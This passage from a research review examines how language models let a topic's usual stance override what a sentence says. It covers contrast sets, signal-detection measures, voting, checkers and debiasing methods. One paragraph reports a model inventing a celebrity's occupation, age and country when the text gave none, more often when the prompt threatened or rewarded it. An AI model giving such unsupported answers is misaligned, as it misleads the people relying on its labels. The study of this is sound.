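*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to *contrast sets*, groups of small edits to an existing test item. Experts write the edits without checking how a model responds, and most of the edits change the correct label. A model's *contrast consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every member right.

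One of their ten datasets has an association problem much like the one in stance detection. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the words after "with" describe the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" they describe the demanding. A program for analysing grammar got both sentences in such pairs right only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues explain that it tended to attach "with" to one of the two earlier words and made little use of what followed.

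The results were much better on a stance dataset. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, was right on 90.3% of the original items and 85.7% of the edited ones, and it got both items right in 78.8% of the 217 pairs. People scored 91.5% on a sample of the original items and 90.3% on a sample of the edited ones. However, the printed example changes the claim from wearing school uniforms to banning them and leaves the argument about uniforms unchanged. Negating the target in this way can't expose a model that answers from the topic.

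In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that negative ones became positive and positive ones negative, with no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the originals and 55.7% of the edited versions, where guessing would give 50%. BERT's accuracy fell less. The small network had probably relied partly on words such as those naming a film's genre, which predicted the verdict in the original reviews and remained after the verdict was reversed.

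### What the other manipulations isolate

A minimal pair can show that the direction words had too little influence, but it can't show why. A model might get "unjust" wrong because of the topic or because it has trouble with negative prefixes. Other manipulations help separate these causes.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it isolates | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target-only input | withholds the sentence | the topic expectation | whether the expectation ever overrides a sentence |
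| Text-only input | hides the target, including in the sentence | how clear the wording is by itself | any effect of the topic |
| Minimal pair | reverses the direction words | the influence of those words | whether topic or grammar caused a failure |
| Negated target | reverses the question | whether the model uses the target | topical association |
| Target swap | changes the topic of a fixed sentence | the effect of the topic | whether a new label is wrong, unless the sentence is explicit |
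| Invented topic | uses a target with no usual framing | reading without a strong expectation | how the model handles a real controversy |

Text-only inputs also test whether a dataset's labels can be predicted from part of the input. Kaushik and colleagues did a version of this check on a task that asks whether one sentence implies another. A small network given only the second sentence still got about 69% of the items right, with three possible answers. Similarly, a classifier could do well on the merger tweets without seeing the target until Kaushal and colleagues added negated targets.

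An invented topic can still carry associations from the words in its name. "The Tarrow tax" would evoke whatever a model associates with taxes, and even "Act" may suggest something respectable. The experimenter should measure which stance the model predicts from the invented name alone, as with any other topic, and discard names for which it strongly favors one stance.

The most useful combination is a minimal pair repeated across topics. If a model correctly labels "I support the Tarrow Act and would vote to keep it" but mislabels the same sentence when the topic is the death penalty, it can parse the grammar. If it also mislabels "I oppose the town library and would vote to get rid of it", neither a bias against one target nor a preference for one label explains both errors.

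### Scoring the crossed test

The *congruence gap* is a model's accuracy on congruent sentences minus its accuracy on incongruent ones. Take a model with 96% on congruent sentences and 78% on incongruent ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. Its overall score depends on the mixture. On a benchmark in which 85% of the sentences are congruent, the model scores

0.85 × 96% + 0.15 × 78% = 93.3%

On a balanced benchmark it scores 87%. Nothing about the model has changed, but its error rate has nearly doubled, from 6.7% to 13%.

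Another measure is the share of matched pairs in which the model gets both members right. The table compares the model with three extreme ways of answering pairs that have one congruent and one incongruent member.

| Way of answering | Score if 85% are congruent | Score if balanced | Congruence gap | Both members right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads every sentence correctly | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
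| The model in the example | 93.3% | 87% | 18 points | 74–78% |
| Always gives the expected label | 85% | 50% | 100 points | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |

The coin shows why a gap of zero proves little by itself. The pair score for the model in the example depends on how many of its errors fall on the same pairs. It can be anywhere from 74%, if no pair has two errors, to 78%, the model's accuracy on incongruent sentences.

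Psychologists use a related rule to measure bias in individuals. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* counts a response as biased only if the person gets the incongruent item wrong and its congruent partner right. Between 18% and 22% of the example model's pairs would meet this rule, and between 0% and 4% would show the opposite pattern, with only the congruent item wrong. The first share is always 18 points higher than the second, which equals the congruence gap.

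Researchers already use the congruence gap to study logic in language models. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The conclusion can follow from the premises and still be false, as in "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Some dogs are cats." Without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. On invalid arguments, it was right on 98% of those with false conclusions and 68% of those with true ones. The two gaps average 35 points. A stance test would average the gap over "for" and "against" sentences.

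SemEval-2026 ran a competition on the same problem, with 960 syllogisms that *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes as balanced across the four combinations. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the ranking formula, which divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE measures the influence of content. A combined score is convenient for ranking but bad for diagnosis. It also depends on the units used for CE. With an accuracy of 87%, entering an influence of 18 points as 0.18 gives about 75, while entering it as 18 gives about 22.

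### Separating a lean from poor reading

The size of the congruence gap depends on both how well a model reads and how far it leans toward the expected answer. A model that reads poorly has more doubtful cases, so the same lean widens the gap more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures reading ability and lean separately.

Treat "against" sentences as the signal. The hit rate H is the share of "against" sentences that the model labels "against", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of "for" sentences that it labels "against". Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. The criterion, c, measures its lean. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models:

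d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. On a topic that leans against, the example model has 96% hits and 22% false alarms. This gives d′ = 1.75 + 0.77 = 2.52 and c = −½ (1.75 − 0.77) = −0.49. A negative c means the model leans toward answering "against".

| Model and topic | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
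| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example model, topic leans against | 96% | 22% | 2.52 | −0.49 |
| Example model, topic leans for | 78% | 4% | 2.52 | +0.49 |
| Model that always favours "against", either topic | 96% | 22% | 2.52 | −0.49 |
| Poor reader with no lean, either topic | 78% | 22% | 1.54 | 0 |

The example model has the same sensitivity on both topics, but its lean reverses when the expected stance does. A general preference for "against" would produce the same lean on both topics, and poor reading would lower sensitivity. A lean of 0.49 produces a gap of 18 points at a sensitivity of 2.52, but about 29 points at 1.5.

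A lean toward the expected answer still isn't proof of the shortcut, because a reader with w = 1 has one too. At the criterion, the topic and the weighted sentence exactly balance. If O is the topic's odds for "against", this gives

w = ln(O) ÷ (−c × d′)

For the example model, −c × d′ is 1.23. With a topic expectation of 4 to 1, w is 1.39 ÷ 1.23, or about 1.1, so the lean is no larger than a sound reader's would be. With an expectation of only 1.5 to 1, w is about 0.3, so the lean is larger than a sound reader's would be. The error rates are the same in both cases, and only the measurement made with the sentence withheld can tell them apart. A model with w = 1.1 could still be a poor reader. If people had a sensitivity of 4 on the same sentences, the model would be losing information, but not because it gives the topic too much weight.

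An experimenter can also state in the prompt how common each answer is. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can recognise AI-written texts, added a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by AI. It also changed the order of the two possible answers. Both changes should affect the lean but not the sensitivity. A stance prompt could state that half of the sentences on each topic are for the target and half against. A reader who believed this would have no reason to lean towards either answer, so any remaining lean that followed the topic would be hard to justify.

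Applying these formulas to the syllogism results shows mostly a change in lean. Qwen called arguments valid much more readily when their conclusions were true. The reported percentages fit groups of 75, 87, 120 and 102 syllogisms. A hit rate of 100% would make d′ infinite, so a standard correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total. Qwen's sensitivity is then about 2.9 for true conclusions and 2.2 for false ones, while its criterion is −1.0 for true conclusions and +0.8 for false ones. The difference in sensitivity is less certain because the correction affects it.

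Psychologists argued for a long time over this distinction in people. Many people accept "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore, all roses are flowers" as valid, although it isn't. In a classic experiment, people accepted 92% of arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. Psychologists took such differences as evidence that belief changes how well people reason.

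But the gap between hit and false-alarm rates can change even when only the lean changes. At a sensitivity of 2.5, someone with no lean has 89% hits and 11% false alarms, a gap of 79 points. With a lean toward accepting (a criterion of −1), the rates are 99% and 40%, a gap of 59 points. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that belief did not generally affect people's ability to distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. Belief mainly changed how willing people were to accept an argument, though individuals differed.

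The simple formulas assume that the evidence from "for" and "against" sentences is equally spread out. Trippas and colleagues found that this assumption worked well enough for people, but it may not for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials on three models and found unequal spreads in all of them, with a larger inequality in the instruction-tuned models. Raising the temperature changed both sensitivity and criterion. A stance test should therefore use token probabilities to calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at many cut-offs, and check that the conclusion doesn't depend on which cut-off is chosen.

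### Threats to validity

Swapping the target can change more than the topic. "A just punishment" makes sense for the death penalty but not for a library. Even "I oppose the town library" is odd enough that a reader might suspect a joke, and discounting a sentence because it is unlikely is not a failure to read it. The wordings have to suit every target, and people have to judge each finished sentence as well as the template.

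Sentences from templates may also be unlike anything people write. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats this as a possible distortion in measurements of models' own political leanings. Models refused 5% of its templated prompts and 2% of those written by a language model. But when the model being tested writes the items, the test may leave out its hardest cases, because a model is unlikely to write or choose a construction that it can't read. For *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026), each model under test wrote three versions of a post with the sentiment reversed, chose the best one, and then had to classify it.

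In the film-review experiment, the human editors too evidently had habits that a classifier could learn, such as adding sarcastic quotation marks. A network trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on other edited reviews but 62.5% on originals. Editing both members of a pair, or writing both from scratch, prevents the edited version from standing out.

The labels can contain the same expectation the test is meant to detect. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) describes a SemEval tweet labeled "against" for legal abortion. Three annotators found no mention of abortion in it and no clue to the writer's view. Two more tweets by the same person showed that "against" was correct. A model that saw only the first tweet answered "none". That was the right reading of the text, but it would be scored as an error.

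Blind relabelling can catch such cases. The annotators should not know the intended label, the model's answer or the topic's measured expectation. Some should see the sentence with the topic masked, as in "I support [POLICY] and would vote to keep it." If these annotators agree on the label, they must have got it from the remaining words. Several people should judge each sentence, including those the model got right. *Whose Side Are You On?* relied on one annotator and acknowledges that its agreement figures measure only consistency with that person.

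Prompt wording can also encourage the association. Pietroń and colleagues changed several features of their prompts at once, so their results can't isolate the effect of the phrase "ongoing public debate". A cleaner comparison would add only that phrase to an otherwise identical prompt and calculate d′ and c for both. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a study of when models refuse unsafe requests, found that changing the system prompt mainly shifted response bias. The effect on stance labels could be similar.

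Finally, a model may have seen the test items during training. The labelled SemEval tweets have been public since 2016 and the labelled UKP corpus since 2018. A model that has memorized an original sentence labels it correctly, but may mislabel the edited version because the memorized label no longer applies. That error looks the same as one caused by ignoring the changed words. Newly written sentences avoid the problem. For published ones, a paraphrase that keeps the stance shows how much rewording alone changes the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues used such a control when they edited the message before the missing one. Paraphrasing it moved the predicted stance by −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, while adding supportive arguments moved it by 0.45, so they could attribute most of the larger shift to the arguments.

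People should take the finished test as well. If they also have an 18-point congruence gap, the incongruent sentences are probably unclear, and the model's gap is weak evidence about models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) classes a text as clear when two people agree on its label, then compares the models with a third person. The third person and the models agreed much less often on texts that the first two people had labeled differently. A stance test could use the same two-person rule to select explicit sentences, as long as the third person's answers are not used in the selection.

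### The tests that come closest

Wang and Song's experiment uses most of the design, but tests facts instead of stances. After measuring each model's knowledge of the 995 public figures, they put the names into short texts about ordinary people. Some texts contradicted the famous person's details, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others matched those details or gave no relevant ones. They also put control names in the same texts, and instructed the models to use only information that the text stated or clearly implied.

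In 1,990 texts, a famous name appeared with details that contradicted what the models had learned about that person. No model gave the learned answer for any of them, even when the text only hinted at the details. The models answered from the text despite strong priors, which is evidence against a severe shortcut in recent models when the wording is clear.

The result was different when the text didn't contain the answer. Given a text saying only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and has a vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation "entertainment". It gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used that person's name than when it used an unrelated control name. The differences for age and country were 14.9 and 6.8 points. Claude and Gemini correctly answered that they couldn't tell. Of GPT's 359 unsupported answers, 354 were true of the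 celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have flagged almost none of them.

Small changes to the instructions increased the effect. Warning GPT that experts would check its labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised the occupation figure by 8.7 points. Offering a bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4 points.

If stance works the same way, recent models should show topical association mainly on neutral sentences, by assigning a stance that the text doesn't express. This fits the large number of neutral sentences that models misread as arguments in the UKP corpus. But it is easy to imagine a private person who shares a celebrity's name, and the texts had none of the concessions and irony of political argument. All three models also ran with a medium level of reasoning. The result therefore can't rule out polarity errors in a quick one-word labelling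 task.

Research on answering questions from a passage uses a similar contrast. *Accept or Repair* (2026) compares ordinary passages with passages in which another name replaces the known answer. It averages scores within each group, then weights the groups equally, so a large number of easy ordinary passages can't hide failures on the altered ones. Stance benchmarks could adopt this scoring method immediately.

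The table compares the closest tests with the full design.

| Test | Measures the expectation separately | Crosses it with the text | What the model judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Song | yes | yes | facts about a person |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | yes | yes | whether an argument is valid |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | no | a user's stance |
| Gardner and colleagues | no | no | an argument's stance toward a claim |
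| Huang and colleagues | no | no | its own agreement with a policy |

None of these studies measures the expected stance for each topic and then varies the stance stated in the sentences independently of it. None compares topics that lean in opposite directions while also including neutral sentences on the same topics. The effort required can't be the main obstacle. Forty topics, each with ten matched sets of "for", "against" and neutral sentences, would need 1,200 sentences. Most of the edits that Gardner and colleagues describe took one to three minutes each, so at that rate writing all the sentences would take between 20 and 60 hours. Running them should also be feasible, since Wang and Song ran more than 120,000 prompts on each model.

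## What reduces the reliance on association

A remedy for topical association should raise w, the weight a model gives to the sentence. Most tests of remedies instead measure overall accuracy or F1, and both can rise without any change in w. If most texts in a collection take the usual side, a model that relies more on the topic will also become more accurate.

Li and colleagues are the main exception, because they report their target-preference score alongside F1. The target-preference score is the spread in a model's recall across stances. It only roughly approximates w, but a lower score is better.

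### Instructions and worked examples

Li and colleagues first told LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 to judge stance from the text and leave out any attitude of their own toward the target. On the SemEval-2016 tweets, GPT-3.5's score fell only from 22.64 to 21.87, and LLaMA-2's from 17.59 to 16.37. On P-Stance, the changes were even smaller, and GPT-3.5's score got worse. Li and colleagues also tried telling the models that tone is a misleading clue to stance, but the corresponding score for tone got worse in four of six comparisons.

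The first instruction may address the wrong cause. Even if a model's own attitude has no effect on its answer, it can still answer "against" because it treats opposition to the death penalty as more common among other people. The prompt suggested earlier, which states that each side is equally common, would address that assumption more directly.

Worked examples had larger effects, but in opposite directions for the two models. With four solved examples that included the reasoning, GPT-3.5's score fell to 13.47 and its macro-F1 rose from 52.8 to 67.6, while LLaMA-2's score rose to 27.56 and its macro-F1 fell slightly. Counting only the "for" and "against" labels, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's F1 improvement came from atheism, where its F1 rose from 25.2 to 65.0. The examples may have clarified the task for that target without making the model give more weight to the sentence.

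Both models are long out of date. Tests published in 2026 don't report a bias score for each target, but Kotte comes fairly close by measuring the share of abortion tweets that three small models labelled "against". The true share was 67.5%. Kotte compared a plain prompt with one that added language about safety, one that described the model as a labelling function, and one that allowed brief reasoning.

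| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety language | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| "Labelling function" | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Brief reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

No prompt helped all three models by more than a couple of points, and the best result was still 13.6 points too low. These models answered "none" too often, so the test provides little evidence about topical association, though it does show that a prompt that helps one model can hurt another. Prompts also have limits on other tasks. In the toxicity experiments of Casanova and colleagues, later prompts corrected only 34.8% of errors.

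### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason first ought to help, because the model writes down what the sentence claims before it gives a label. In the coin-toss experiments, writing out the counts brought the models' estimates close to the right answer. But reasoning can also lead a model to the topic's usual stance, and the results for stance are mixed.

Pietroń and colleagues tried step-by-step prompts on the six Llama models, which have no built-in reasoning. On the UKP corpus, the three largest gained about four points of accuracy over their average with ordinary prompts. On Args.me, all six got worse, and the three largest lost between 4.2 and 5.4 points.

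*Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* tested four open models on four sets of tweets, and step-by-step prompting lowered macro-F1 for every model on three of the sets. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 62.5 to 53.5 on SemEval-2016 and from 65.1 to 55.3 on tweets about COVID-19.

In the same study, each model also reviewed its own label and changed it if necessary. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's macro-F1 on German COVID-19 tweets from 45.2 to 51.6, mostly by changing labels to "none", the correct label for 80% of those tweets. On the three more balanced datasets, the review made little difference. A review that moves labels toward the most common answer can improve a score in the same way the topical shortcut does.

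### Why voting can't remove a shared error

Pietroń and colleagues also gave each model every sentence in four differently worded prompts and took the most common label, using the model's stated certainty to break ties. This raised average accuracy by 4.5 points on UKP and 2.8 on Args.me. Weighting every vote by stated certainty instead raised it by only 2.4 points on UKP, but by 2.9 on Args.me. One small Llama model often gave a certainty of zero for labels that were right more often than chance, so the weighting discarded useful votes.

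The gains from voting are measured against the average prompt, so they would be smaller for someone already using the best of the four. GPT-5.2 improved by 2.4 points on UKP and 0.5 on Args.me. For gpt-oss-120b, voting also compensated for two faulty runs in which the model apparently gave the same answer every time. Excluding those runs from the baseline reduces its gain on UKP from 4.9 points to about 3.5.

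Voting works well when each prompt makes different mistakes. If three prompts independently get a sentence wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

This is lower than p when p is below 50% and higher when p is above 50%. Differently worded prompts share the topic expectation, just as repeated runs of one prompt do, and that expectation can push p above 50% for incongruent sentences. The next table uses the earlier example of explicit sentences, a topic expectation of 4 to 1 and a w of 0.3. It assumes the model picks each label as often as its probabilities imply.

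| Sentences | One prompt wrong | Majority of three wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congruent | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Incongruent | 55.3% | 57.9% |
| All, if 80% are congruent | 16.8% | 12.8% |

Accuracy rises by four points, about as much as in the real test on UKP, but the congruence gap widens from 48 to 56 points. The gain in the real test could have come from better reading, but Pietroń and colleagues measured only accuracy and F1, which would look the same if it came from heavier reliance on association.

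Li and colleagues measured bias after sampling several reasoned answers and taking the majority. Compared with a single reasoned answer, the tone score got worse in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the target score got worse in four. On SemEval-2016, GPT-3.5's target score worsened from 13.47 to 16.03, while LLaMA-2's stayed at about 27. Voting seems to strengthen a bias that the individual answers share.

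Combining votes from different models should help more than repeated votes from one model, provided that the models don't all associate the topic with the same stance. *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a report on a stance detection competition, describes leading systems that combined several language models or retrieved extra material for the prompt. Another team asked one model the same question ten times and took the majority answer, which is the form of voting least likely to remove an association that all the answers share. The leaderboard rankings don't show which errors each system removed.

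### A checker that can't see the first label

A second model can also pick out doubtful labels for people to reread. In the method of Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, Llama 3.3 70B reads the target and the text but not the first model's label. It rates the evidence for each possible stance from 0 (none) to 3 (strong and direct). The risk score is then

risk = highest rating for any other label − rating for the first label

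Suppose the first model labels "The death penalty is harsh but necessary" as "against", and the checker gives "for" a 3 and "against" a 1. The risk is 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, so a person would reread this sentence early. The method seems well suited to incongruent sentences because the checker must rate the evidence for the unexpected stance separately.

Sabbaghan and Caragea tested it on 5,206 texts and the labels from three open models. The table scores several signals on how well they ranked wrong labels above right ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

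| Signal | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Blind checker | 0.735 |
| Token probability | 0.719 |
| The same checker, shown the first label | 0.710 |
| Each model checking its own labels blind | 0.638 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.562 |

Rereading the fifth of the labels that the checker rates riskiest would catch 41% of the errors, compared with 37% for token probability. But on tweets about COVID-19, token probability did better for all three models. Self-checking may have done poorly because models repeat their own misreadings, but size could also explain the result, since Llama 3.3 is much larger than the models it checked. The study measures how well the method finds errors of any kind, not topical association errors in particular. If the checker has the same topic expectation as the first model, it may rate those errors as low risk.

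### Correcting the label afterwards

Li and colleagues got their largest reductions in bias by adding a small trained network after the language model. They call the method FACTUAL, and it works like this:

1. The language model sees four worked examples and a new text, then gives a stance and its reasons.
2. RoBERTa, the small relative of BERT, receives the text, the target, the stance and the reasons, and outputs a corrected stance.
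3. To make extra training examples, GPT-3.5 rewrites each training text in two ways. One rewrite changes the words and tone but keeps the stance, so the label stays the same. The other reverses the stance, so the label reverses too.
4. RoBERTa trains on the original texts and both kinds of rewrite.

The reversed examples address topical association most directly. Each supportive text about a target now has an opposing partner, so the target alone no longer helps predict whether a text is "for" or "against". Niven and Kao used the same idea when they negated every claim to make individual words useless as cues. The examples that change only the tone should also stop the network from treating an angry text as an opposing one.

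For the SemEval-2016 results, the network trained on other tweets about the same five targets. F1 is averaged over the "for" and "against" classes.

| Correction | LLaMA-2 target score | LLaMA-2 F1 | GPT-3.5 target score | GPT-3.5 F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.6 | 68.0 | 13.5 | 73.3 |
| Network, original tweets only | 12.1 | 71.6 | 11.8 | 70.4 |
| With tone changes | 14.8 | 69.4 | 10.2 | 71.7 |
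| With reversals | 13.3 | 71.3 | 11.8 | 74.1 |
| With both (FACTUAL) | 5.5 | 73.8 | 7.7 | 76.2 |

Neither kind of rewrite lowered the target score much by itself, but using both brought it well below the score with plain prompts. It isn't clear why both are needed. One possibility is that reversing a text usually changes its tone too, so a network trained only on reversals could learn to rely on tone.

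The experiment also shows that models with similar F1 scores can differ in bias. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 directly on the labelled tweets, and it reached an F1 of 72.7, close to FACTUAL's 73.8. Its target score was 25.1, while FACTUAL's was 5.5. Part of that difference may come from the "neither" label, which counts toward the target score but whose own F1 is not included in the average.

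Correction is harder on new topics. On tweets about a target absent from the network's training data, FACTUAL raised LLaMA-2's average F1 from 65.1 to 69.6 and GPT-3.5's from 71.5 to 72.5. Without the rewritten examples, the network lowered these averages to 59.8 and 61.4. Even with them, GPT-3.5 lost about four points each on abortion and climate change.

Li and colleagues don't give target scores for this harder SemEval test. Their bias results for unseen topics come from VAST, where a single score covers all the topics. (Two of the VAST target scores differ by exactly ten points between tables in the paper.) FACTUAL is therefore good evidence that training can reduce measured bias on familiar targets, at least in two old models. It is still unclear whether training does so for a topic without labelled examples.

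### Subtracting the expectation

Another approach is to estimate the unwanted influence and subtract it. Yuan, Zhao and Qin did this for BERT in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022). Their classifier makes one prediction from the text and target together and another from the text alone, then subtracts the second from the first. This subtraction is meant to correct the opposite fault, in which a classifier ignores the target. To reduce topical association, one would instead subtract the prediction made from the topic alone.

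Complete subtraction would go too far, because it would remove the expectation even where a sound reader needs it. A more flexible formula appears in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), which describes several methods for making a language model rely more on the text in its prompt. Applied to stance, it would combine the probabilities for each label with and without the sentence:

combined probability ∝ (probability without the sentence)^(1 − τ) × (probability with the sentence)^τ

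The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If a model follows the weighted log-odds formula, the combination gives

log-odds = log-odds from the topic + τ × w × log-odds from the sentence

Setting τ to 1/w gives the sentence its full weight without changing the topic's contribution. With a w of 0.3, τ is about 3.3, and the answer for the explicit death penalty sentence changes from "against" at 55% to "for" at 93%, the same answer a sound reader gives.

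This correction requires knowing w. If the model's w were already 1, a τ of 3.3 would turn the ironic sentence's 2 to 1 into about 10 to 1. That would outweigh the topic's 4 to 1, and the model would take the irony literally. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* makes a related point, that strengthening the context can do harm when a model's prior knowledge is more reliable than the context or already agrees with it. The correction also requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and it has not been tested on stance.

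### Background information can add a lean

Some remedies remove information. Elbouanani and colleagues, for example, replaced real names with invented ones. Other remedies add information, which should help the model understand short or obscure texts, but the added text can have its own slant.

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, gave eight models the same tweets with and without background on the target. Adding Wikipedia text lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and adding web search text lowered it in 22. They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the Wikipedia text to favour or oppose the target. The opposing version lowered Claude 3 Haiku's macro-F1 on SemEval-2016 by 20.5 points, compared with 5.1 for the original text.

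To find out why, they compared how often a model's label matched the stance it detected in the background, with and without that background in the prompt. On average, labels moved toward the background's stance in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and more of these changes were harmful than helpful. Because the tweets stayed the same, this is an experimental measurement of bias. It comes close to changing a topic's usual framing and seeing how the labels change, although a paragraph in the prompt may affect a model differently from what it learned in pretraining.

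Performance still fell in most cases when Nguyen and Kim used step-by-step prompts that told the models to use the background without adopting its stance. Further training helped, but in one of their two set-ups, 25 of 48 trained models still did worse with background than without it.

*Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* found a similar problem with background that a language model had written for each tweet. Adding the background lowered the average macro-F1 of four newer models on all four datasets, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. On three of the datasets, the harm was concentrated where the background contained stance words. The averages combine many changes in both directions. On SemEval-2016, the background corrected GPT-OSS-20B's label for 17% of the tweets and made a correct label wrong for 14%.

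A short description of the target, written once without reference to any tweet, raised the average by 5.1 points on SemEval-2016 and 3.5 on the merger tweets, but lowered it slightly on the German ones. These gains seem to conflict with the harm from Wikipedia text, though differences in length, wording and models could all explain the discrepancy. A researcher who wants to add background should probably start with a plain definition and check that it doesn't change the labels of explicit sentences.

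### Newer models

Waiting for better models may also help. In October 2026, *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* compared the specialised model Jev with four language models on 3,006 VAST comments and 2,584 Chinese conversations. None of the language models used a reasoning step. The error counts in the table are for the conversations.

| Model | Accuracy on VAST | Accuracy on conversations | "For" and "against" confused | Errors involving "neutral" |
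| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% | 35 | 620 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% | 101 | 609 |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% | 373 | 702 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% | 275 | 803 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% | 462 | 711 |

GPT-5.6 made a polarity error on only 1.4% of the conversations, so topical association could have reversed the stance in no more than that. This is encouraging, especially as the models had to answer without reasoning first. But the study didn't measure any topic's expected stance, so the error rate may be low because few of the texts were incongruent.

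Higher accuracy doesn't by itself show a smaller bias. Jev and GPT-5.6 were almost equally accurate on VAST, but Jev confused "for" and "against" more than ten times as often in the conversations. Newer models also aren't always more accurate. After training on VAST's labelled examples, the much older Qwen2.5-7B reached 79.3% on VAST, higher than all five newer models.

Nearly 95% of GPT-5.6's errors in the conversations involved "neutral", the label where topical leanings appeared in the UKP corpus. The published counts combine both directions and all 45 targets, so the errors could be evenly balanced or follow each target's usual framing. Sorting them by target and direction would be a quick first check and require no new labels.
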